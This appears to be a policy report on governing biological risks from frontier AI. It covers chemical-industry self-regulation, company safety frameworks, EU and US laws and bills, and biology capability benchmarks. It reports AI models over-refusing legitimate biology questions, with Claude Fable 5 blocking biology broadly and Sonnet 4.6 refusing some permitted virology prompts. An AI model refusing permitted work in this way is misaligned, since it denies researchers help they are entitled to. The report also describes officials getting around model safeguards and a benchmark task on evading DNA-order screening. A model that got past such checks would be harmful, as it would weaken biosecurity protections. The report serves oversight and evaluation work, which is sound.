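The chemical industry tried voluntary oversight on a large scale after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the main US trade association launched Responsible Care, which all its members had to join. The programme had ten principles and more than a hundred management practices, but companies set their own targets and graded their own progress. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

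In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) studied whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions reports that US factories had to file with the Environmental Protection Agency from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

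Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of the programme. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members, and in some analyses they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so it is safer to conclude that they found no benefit from membership than that membership made firms worse. They suggest that some companies used the programme as a "smoke screen". If every member can display the same commitment, outsiders find it harder to tell which ones are keeping it.

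The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, possibly because the programme drew attention to the firms outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. King and Lenox also note that this is a single case.

King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with the nuclear power industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which had a much better reputation. The institute had few members, and they faced less economic competition. It could also turn to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from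 "informed outsiders", people who are independent of the industry and know enough to judge its performance.

Responsible Care later moved in this direction. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports the industry's response to the research, which was that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, says that a federal report credited the study with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. It adds that more effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often have third parties check compliance.

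Frontier AI has few leading developers, so it resembles nuclear power more than chemicals, and companies may find it easier to watch one another. They also share a reputation. Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* that a whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which gives companies a reason to cooperate but also tempts each one to leave the effort to others. The main difference from chemicals is that nobody has a count of the biological attacks that AI companies have helped or prevented, whereas King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law made factories report their emissions.

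### What AI companies have promised and published

Company safety frameworks are the nearest equivalent in AI to the Responsible Care codes. Twelve developers published them after an international summit in Seoul in 2024.

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn mainly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have scored much higher by adopting measures already in other companies' frameworks.

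Most companies made almost no commitment to look for risks they had not already identified. All scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and they often used words such as "severe" without a measurable definition. Many wrote only that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development. Several assessed their own risk relative to competitors', which could let standards fall across the industry. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

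The criteria were deliberately demanding for such a young industry. The scores also cover only what companies wrote, so good private practices would not make up for a vague document, and breaking an impressive promise would not lower a score. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Some companies have since changed their documents, including Anthropic, which replaced its own with a new version in February 2026.

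*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of the frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. It also checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would learn about each significant change. By a strict standard, companies failed to identify 64% of the changes. This fell to 30% when mentioning the general subject of a change was enough. By the strict standard, companies left out 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

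An AI model did much of the coding, with Zhu as the only human reviewer, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Weakening a commitment can also be reasonable, since a company may learn that a precaution was unnecessary. But outsiders cannot ask why a company changed a commitment if it does not disclose the change.

Companies have also differed in whether they publish biological test results. In June 2025, Ho and Berg looked at eight developers and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had reported biological evaluations of their models, but found none from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. The companies that published gave different amounts of detail. Anthropic described ten evaluations for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI described four for o3 and o4-mini.

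That count is now out of date. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the model card that Stelling and colleagues say its framework had led people to expect, but published one with biology results the following month. By the end of 2025, Mistral had still not published the framework it promised in Seoul, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made that promise nor published a framework. Zhu still counted only twelve developers with frameworks in September 2026.

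### The defence of voluntary oversight

Defenders of voluntary oversight can point out that companies have already done much of what critics want. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards without proof that their models had crossed a threshold, and Ho and Berg thought Anthropic's decision was largely justified. No law required these precautions, and a company that acted on the calculation in the worked example would probably have taken fewer of them.

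These decisions show that some companies will make real sacrifices to reduce a risk they cannot measure, but not that others will do the same. Public safety depends partly on the least careful company with a sufficiently capable model, and in 2025 four of the eight companies in Epoch AI's count had published no biological results. It is also hard to know how voluntary the precautions were, because governments were already discussing regulation and, as King argues, the threat of regulation can make a voluntary programme work.

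Reputation gives companies another reason to be careful. Stelling and colleagues suggest that public ratings can influence companies that want to recruit good staff and stay on good terms with regulators. Companies may also fear losing customers, especially businesses that do not want a supplier caught up in a scandal. But fear of losing customers after an attack has the same limit as fear of being sued. The company in the example can lose no more than its $100 billion, so even if an attack were certain to cost it everything, it would have reason to spend only $10 million on the safeguard. Customer pressure also works best when the buyers know that they are the ones in danger. In an epidemic, most of the victims would never have bought anything from the company.

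Reputational pressure works better before an attack, when customers, employees and journalists can compare what companies are doing. To do so, they need test results that are roughly comparable across companies and some assurance that the results are true.

The argument about speed is harder to answer. Companies can change a threshold or add a classifier within weeks, and Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Legislation takes much longer and may be out of date by the time it passes. Mandatory rules can also be clumsy, and the people who write them usually know less about the technology than the companies do. These are good reasons to leave many technical details to the companies.

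But the flexibility that lets a company strengthen its rules quickly also lets it weaken them just as quickly, and most of the changes in Zhu's study were weakenings. Companies can keep this flexibility and still let others see what they are doing. Since version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic has published a marked-up copy with every revision. Zhu checked one of these copies in full and found that it marked all five significant changes. xAI has revised its framework four times without publishing any account of what it changed.

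## What the law requires, and what it leaves to companies

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish and justify any important change to their safety frameworks. They are still free to weaken them. Other governments leave more or less to companies, and four questions bring out the differences:

- Must anyone test a model for dangerous capabilities before people use it?
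- Does someone outside the company check the results?
- Does a bad result oblige the company to act, for instance by delaying a release?
- Do the rules reach open-weight models and biological AI models?

Governance is weak where the answers to the four questions are no. In December 2026, none of the main rules in force had a clear yes on all four, and the American proposals that would go furthest were still drafts or newly introduced bills.

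### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons by any means, including with AI. But its duties fall on governments, and it has no body to verify that they comply. Members are supposed to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories, but many do not. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where each permanent member has a veto. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, against the United States and Ukraine, and the Council voted down its request for an investigation.

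Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have added compulsory declarations, visits to facilities and investigations. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. In 2022 the treaty's members set up a working group to consider ways to strengthen it, including verification. The group's December 2024 session ended without agreement even on two modest additions, a body to review new science and another to organise technical assistance.

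The American objection about cheats applies less to AI models. Laboratory inspectors have to infer what the owners intend, while someone testing a model only has to find out what it enables people to do. The objection about secrets still applies, since a thorough test may require access to material that a company wants to keep from rivals.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to a legal duty to test. Since 2 August 2025, it has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

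The European Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act includes little detail on how to test for biological risk. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds some for companies that choose to sign it. Signatories must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and bring in outside evaluators. They can skip outside evaluation if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Meta declined to sign, but it still has to meet the Act's requirements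 another way.

Even a company that signs keeps a good deal of discretion. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report of October 2026 from a research organisation on AI policy, identifies three gaps:

- Companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so the AI Office can't easily compare their biological evaluations.
- Most evaluations concentrate on the version of a model that ordinary customers use. Other versions, such as those in trusted-access programmes, get less consistent attention.
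- The Office sees little of how companies monitor, escalate and respond to worrying biological findings, before or after a release.

The gap in trusted-access requirements may matter most for paired models such as Fable and Mythos. A reassuring test of the public version is little evidence of what an approved user could do with the restricted version, or of what would happen if someone stole that user's account.

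GovAI makes nine recommendations, including a standard format for reporting uplift and a named response for each capability threshold. Naming the response in advance would make it harder for a company to wait until its model crosses a threshold before deciding what to do. Companies could adopt much of this under the existing Code, but some recommendations depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

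The Act covers large open-weight models. Its exemptions for open-source software do not apply to models that pose systemic risk. Most biological AI models are not subject to these duties because they are not general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines use the ability to generate language, or images or video from text, as a criterion for general-purpose models, and a model that produces genome sequences can do none of these. The Act also exempts models that developers build solely for scientific research.

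Biological models may also be too small to reach the legal thresholds for training compute. Evo 2, for example, has roughly 40 billion parameters and was trained on nine trillion base pairs. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each unit of data, which gives 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9 × 10¹²), or about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a fifth of the European threshold and about a fiftieth of the 10²⁶ operations that American laws and bills commonly use. These thresholds pick out models that are expensive to train. Expense has been a fair guide to ability for language models, but a specialised biological model could be cheap to train and still warrant concern.

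### American states, the UK and China

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. Catastrophic risks include expert-level help with biological weapons. These developers must also disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, though the law doesn't require them to use any. A breach can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

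The law therefore makes a company's voluntary promises legally binding, but the company still decides what to promise. The fine is also small compared with what a company could save by breaking a promise. A company that skipped a $50 million safeguard in its own framework could pay the maximum fine for one violation and still save $49 million, though it might care more about the bad publicity.

Incident reporting is poorly suited to biological misuse. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that parts of the definitions of a "critical safety incident" in the California and New York laws require actual harm, such as death or injury, where a June 2026 federal draft did not. An attempt that a company detects and blocks would probably not count under the state definitions. They would not clearly have required Anthropic to report the five cases it disclosed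 in September, because nobody is known to have been hurt.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles SB 53, but it sets a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creates a state office to oversee developers. Like SB 53, it does not require independent audits. In 2026 Virginia took up a study of independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check developers' safety work under public supervision. A study places no obligations on companies, but it may show whether such bodies could work before a state relies on them.

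According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a consensus is emerging among American states and foreign governments that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks. Governments can agree on publication more easily than on outside testing or a power to stop a release, but publication alone leaves the company to decide whether to allow outside testing and whether to stop a release.

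California may go further. On 18 November 2026, the state released a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom that proposes independent monitors inside AI companies and emergency shutdown orders when a catastrophe is imminent. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said the next day that he would work with the legislature starting in January to carry out the recommendations.

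In the UK, the AI Security Institute, a government body with its own technical staff, tests frontier models with the voluntary cooperation of their developers. The government promised in 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models but had introduced no bill by the end of 2025. In China, binding rules in force since August 2023 can require companies that offer generative AI to the public to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. Those checks deal largely with the content models produce, including politically sensitive content. A Chinese framework of September 2025 names help with biological weapons as a risk, but it is non-binding guidance.

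### The Claude Fable episode

The United States had no federal statute on frontier AI safety in 2026, but its government took the year's most forceful action against a model. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article by two members of Congress, describes participation as voluntary. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, before a 30-day review begun after the order could have finished.

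By 13 June the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to block foreign access to both models, reportedly after officials found ways around their safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The company, which was reportedly given 90 minutes to comply, withdrew Fable everywhere.

An unnamed senior official then accused the company of "recklessness" in its response to the weaknesses, as Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review of the national security concerns, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access began to return the next day, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the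 model’s return*.

The reason for the order is still disputed. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) says the government never explained the controls to Anthropic, and links them to an earlier Pentagon decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. Both accounts could be partly true, since an official may brief a journalist without giving the company formal reasons.

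The government had shown it could make a company respond within hours, which no AI safety law then in force had done. But nobody had published in advance what would trigger such an order or what Anthropic would have to do to get it lifted, so other developers could learn little from the case about how to avoid a similar order. Export controls also sort users by nationality, which is a poor guide to who might misuse biology. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters, for example, was an American who worked at an Army laboratory.

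### Federal policy since June

The federal government has since built a more regular process for reviewing advanced models. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many of its details remained confidential. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) said that a bill requiring approval for each release would be "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". If this is right, the review is formally voluntary but works much like a licence. After the events of June, developers have good reason to cooperate. The public, however, has no way to know what the reviewers test for in biology or what result would hold up a release.

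A small centre in the Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is largely responsible for the testing. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the same story as run by ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). An agency in this position can be independent of the companies but not of politicians, who may want to favour one company or punish another.

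The White House's Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). At its first meeting, it commissioned a report on AI risks that is to cover biosecurity, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

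Six companies signed an accord with the White House in September that set no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

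These promises would bring outsiders into companies that have mostly assessed themselves, and sooner than any bill could. But Stan points out that they are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The standards are also internal, so each company may end up writing the rules its own auditor applies. The signatories don't include Amazon, Microsoft or any European or Chinese developer.

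| Rules in December 2026 | Must anyone test? | Does an outsider check? | Must the company act on a bad result? | Open-weight and biological models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | No | No | No | Bans weapons, but has no rules for models |
| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | Yes, for the largest general-purpose models | The regulator may; the Code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions | The Commission can order it to | Large open-weight models yes, most biological models no |
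| California SB 53 (January 2026) | Yes, by methods the company chooses | Not required | Only as its own framework provides | Large open-weight models yes, most biological models no |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much as in California | Not required | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| White House accord (dates set in December 2026) | No legal duty | Promised, with no date for results | No legal duty | Only those of the six signatories |

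### Three proposals in Congress

Three proposals would write federal oversight into law. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, outlined a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to another release carried by the same service.

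MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE would all set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation regime, and would let the government block dangerous models. In Hashim and colleagues' comparison, MONITOR would require approval before each release of an advanced model, while FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent verification organisations to do the checking. SAFE would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them.

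SAFE would also set safety standards that models must meet. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, and it is the only one with sponsors from both parties. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This fits an AI agent that hacks a company on its own better than a user who deliberately gets help with a weapon, so it may not close the gap in liability for biological misuse.

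Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the government's evaluators would start work in mid-2028. By comparison, Anthropic released three generations of Fable and Mythos between June and November 2026.

The July version of FRONTIER defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). For biological weapons, the risk must come from assistance "not otherwise publicly available", which is close to uplift.

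A developer's duties would increase with its revenue and AI spending. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model. Developers with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and spending above $10 billion would have to retain a verification organisation that could see unredacted records at any time. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

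Breaking these rules could cost $1 million per violation per day. After 50 days, a single violation would cost as much as the $50 million safeguard that the company in the earlier example had no financial reason to adopt. A fine can be imposed before any attack happens and without tracing one to a model, so it avoids the main weakness of liability, but only if the law or the company's framework requires the precaution that was skipped.

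The verifier would have to make the harder judgement of whether a company has reduced risk to an "acceptable" level, which the bill defines as the point at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In biology, the benefits are fairly visible, but the experts in the forecasting survey disagreed widely about the danger, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

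FRONTIER's emergency powers read like a response to the Fable episode, whether or not the drafters intended one. The Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, but it would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then seek review in court. Under these rules, the Secretary could still have acted within hours in June, but would have had to give Anthropic the reasons.

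It is less clear how these powers would apply to biology. The July summary describes an imminent catastrophic risk as "present or impending". A model that gives many people a slightly better chance of making a weapon creates a risk that is present today, even if an attack is years away or never happens. A court might accept that as enough, or it might expect evidence of a particular plot, which would defeat the purpose of measuring capability in advance.

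### Objections to mandatory rules

Writing rules into law may lock in today's tests. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, said in a statement collected by Capitol Releases that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". He prefers competing verifiers whom the government holds accountable for results. The risk is real in biology, where several tests have already become too easy for models. But a statute can require testing without naming specific tests. FRONTIER leaves minimum requirements to a regulator, who would have 180 days to write them and could revise them later.

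This makes the regulator's competence more important. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposal to make release conditional on an assessment. It warns that such a requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity" (CAISI is an earlier abbreviation for the Commerce Department's centre). The centre would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The institute also questions the plan to build a private market of assessors from scratch, because a government team might be faster and more independent when there are only about five frontier companies to cover. The centre's present condition gives little reason to think it could do the job soon.

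Critics also worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. This worry grew in October 2026, when Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was. A large company may also welcome expensive requirements that a new rival could not afford.

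Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other groups drew the opposite lesson in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September. They want the government to set binding standards, because they do not trust companies to write their own, and to make independent audits mandatory. The risk that industry will capture its overseers is a weak argument for voluntary oversight, where the company already writes the rules, but a better one for protecting the independence of whoever does the checking. FRONTIER's July text would require Congress's auditors to report every year on whether verification organisations were still independent of the industry.

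The burden on small developers is easier to limit. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who sponsored the earlier version of FRONTIER, argued that tying its duties to very large AI spending spares smaller innovators needless red tape. Almost no start-up or university laboratory spends $1 billion on AI, so the heavier duties would apply to very few of them.

However, the exemption may also cover risky models. A small company might fine-tune or copy a powerful model cheaply, and specialised biological models fall far below the threshold. The July summary describes a power for the regulator to raise the thresholds, but none to lower them. If models that took much less computing power became dangerous, the regulator might need Congress to act. A better threshold for biology might combine size with a short test, so that a small model faced further duties only if it performed well on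 a worrying task.

Some compulsory safeguards would block legitimate research, as scientists complain, but a requirement to test models would not by itself block any questions. Anthropic chose to block biology questions broadly in Fable 5 out of caution, and no law limited how many harmless questions it could refuse. A regulator could ask companies to report how often their safeguards stop legitimate work, which would give scientists better evidence for their complaints than they have now.

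Moving abroad to escape the rules would do little to help developers who still wanted European customers, because the EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. A developer could give up a small market, but giving up Europe or the United States would be expensive. Unpredictable government action can also drive companies away. In June, Anthropic lost access to its worldwide market for at least two weeks under powers that Congress had not written for AI.

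In the United States, the debate is mostly about whether a federal law should replace state laws. Companies dislike having to follow fifty sets of rules. The Great American AI Act, the June draft that preceded FRONTIER, would have overridden many state AI laws and drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but "net-negative as written" because of how much state law it would override.

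FRONTIER's July version would still have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The November revision made the federal rules a minimum, as the SAFE draft does. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. Under a federal minimum, companies have more than one set of rules to follow, but California could still set and enforce stronger rules if the federal law were weak or badly enforced.

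Congress and California can do little about an open-weight model that a developer publishes from a country without such rules. A law can penalise the developer if it does business in the United States and can bar American companies from hosting the model, but it cannot stop someone from downloading the model and running it at home.

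## Capability evaluations: what they measure and how they are built

Laws that require companies to test their models mostly don't specify what a good test looks like. The fourth premise, that a developer can measure what a model enables people to do before anyone attempts an attack, depends on the answer.

Many capability evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer can mark. Ho and Berg reviewed company reports in 2025 and found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They are popular partly because they are the only kind of evaluation that outsiders can easily compare across companies and over time.

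### The parts of a structured evaluation

A structured evaluation has six parts:

- a threat scenario, which states who might use the model and for what
- a task that stands in for part of the scenario, because nobody can safely test the real thing
- a human baseline, so that a score means something
- elicitation, a serious effort to draw out the model's best performance
- a scoring rule
- a decision, fixed in advance, about what the developer will do at a given score

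*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a SecureBio benchmark that has the first five. In its scenario, someone uses an AI agent to obtain dangerous DNA. Each of its three tasks represents one step: designing pieces of DNA, getting an order past the checks that DNA makers run, and programming a laboratory robot to join the pieces. The tasks do not cover the whole route, and Liu and colleagues withheld the prompt for the screening task from the paper.

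In the robot task, which is harmless in itself, the agent has to write a program that makes a commercial liquid-handling robot carry out DNA assembly, a routine procedure in molecular biology. The agent can run code, search the web and test its program in a simulator. A computer marks the program against set criteria, such as whether it runs and whether it uses the right amounts of the right liquids, and gives partial credit. Two teams that mark the same program should get the same score, because nobody has to judge whether an answer sounds expert.

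For the baseline, SecureBio hired biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, plus at least a year of relevant laboratory work and two years of programming. They had up to five hours per task, earned $200 for each one they finished, and could not use AI. The nine whose results counted on the robot task averaged 20%.

Liu and colleagues gave eight models the same tools, set each to its maximum reasoning effort and ran every task ten times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100% on the robot task in all ten runs. The weakest model, Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 51%.

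A further test checked whether success in the simulator carried over to a real robot. An older OpenAI model, o4-mini, wrote the programs, while a human assistant sent it photographs of the equipment and copied back any error messages. All three attempts assembled the DNA correctly. The model did better than in the simulator, where it did not always check its own work, because the assistant kept returning errors until the program ran. A fairly small change in how people work with a model can therefore affect what it appears able to do.

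The comparison with experts is weak partly because every task was turned into a programming problem. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this suited the models better than the biologists, who would normally design DNA with dedicated software. Some experts lost marks through coding errors. Feedback after the first task would probably also have helped the experts spend their time better on the next. Letting them use their usual tools would make the comparison fairer, and the gap might then shrink.

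ABC-Bench does not include the sixth part, the decision. Liu and colleagues recommend that developers restrict the screening capability for everyone and offer tiered access to the other two, but they don't specify a score that would trigger either step. Company frameworks are supposed to set these triggers, but often define them loosely. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had not said what result would put a model over its CB-2 threshold. In one of the results he quotes, graders estimated that some expert teams' work with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it. The corresponding estimate for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days.

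The LessWrong post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that companies make many of their decisions in the grey area between thresholds. Anthropic, for example, took protective measures against novel weapons even though it judged that its model fell short of the CB-2 threshold. The post proposes keeping the main thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model removes an attacker's bottlenecks. These levels would give a company reason to act earlier, but each would still need a measurable definition.

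### Types of test and their latest scores

Knowledge questions are the simplest type of capability evaluation. The best known are in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice benchmark from 2024 with sections on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes WMDP's biology section as a widely used stand-in for the ability to assist misuse. Developers also use it to check "unlearning", the attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. A high score shows that a model can pick out the right fact from a list, but it doesn't show that the model can guide someone through an experiment.

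The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes closer to measuring practical help. Its 322 questions, some with images, test tacit knowledge of how to carry out virology experiments and work out what went wrong in them. They cover methods with dual-use potential but exclude overtly hazardous material. In the multiple-response version, a model must select every correct option to get a mark, so scores that look low can still be very good. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025 and beat 94% of the virologists.

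Scores have kept rising. A version of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested in April 2026 scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for the model that OpenAI released to selected organisations that June. OpenAI has since released two more generations of models.

| Test | What it measures | Human experts | Model scores |
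|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 22.1% on average | o3 43.8%, GPT-5.5 52.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol about 54% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Everyday laboratory methods | All below GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 56.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol about 60% |
| World-Class Bio | Knowledge that only a handful of specialists have | All below GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol 68% |
| ABC-Bench, DNA design | Designing pieces of DNA that fit together | 33% on average | Gemini 3.1 Pro 94% |
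| ABC-Bench, screening | Getting past checks on DNA orders | 22% on average | 78% for the best of the models that attempted it |
| ABC-Bench, robot | Programming a laboratory robot | 20% on average | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 100% |

The models did worst on the screening task, for which they could find no published method. Liu and colleagues infer that models apply established biology at an expert level but are weaker at inventing something new. Anthropic gave a similar reason for judging that its models fell short of CB-2.

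A perfect score on one step is also weak evidence of how much a model would help with the whole attack. Suppose an attack takes five steps, and someone working alone has a 60% chance of completing each, or about an 8% chance of completing all five (0.6⁵). A model that made one step certain would raise this only to 13% (0.6⁴), while a model that raised every step to 90% would raise it to 59% (0.9⁵). The numbers are invented, and real attackers can retry a failed step, but the example shows that modest help on every step could matter more than mastery of one, which is why Liu and colleagues want benchmarks that cover a chain of steps together.

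SecureBio combines its results into a Bio Capabilities Index, using the same method as Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities. A single number makes it easier to follow a trend across tests that differ in difficulty. SecureBio reports that scores have clearly risen over successive generations of models, but some newer models score below older ones from the same family because they refuse more questions. A fall in the index can therefore mean that a company has added safeguards to a model at least as capable as its predecessor.

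SecureBio built or helped build every test in the table. If it has misjudged which skills an attacker would need, the mistake will affect all the scores.

### Why a refusal does not prove inability

BioTIER, another SecureBio benchmark, tests whether a model refuses direct requests rather than what it can do. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 prompts. Models should refuse 398 of them for ordinary users and answer the other 144, which are harmless or only close to a dangerous subject. The 398 include 149 prompts on dual-use research that a company might reasonably let its model answer for a verified scientist.

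Marshall and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on 52 models from ten developers. If a company's filter did not block the request, three other AI models voted on whether the reply contained the substance of what the prompt asked for. Correct refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for an open-weight model to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and no open-weight model reached 50%.

The most cautious models also refused more legitimate questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% of the prompts it should have answered, while most models answered over 98%. Its mistaken refusals were concentrated near the boundary, in subjects such as virology and biosafety, so a virologist might encounter them often but a student of general biology rarely would.

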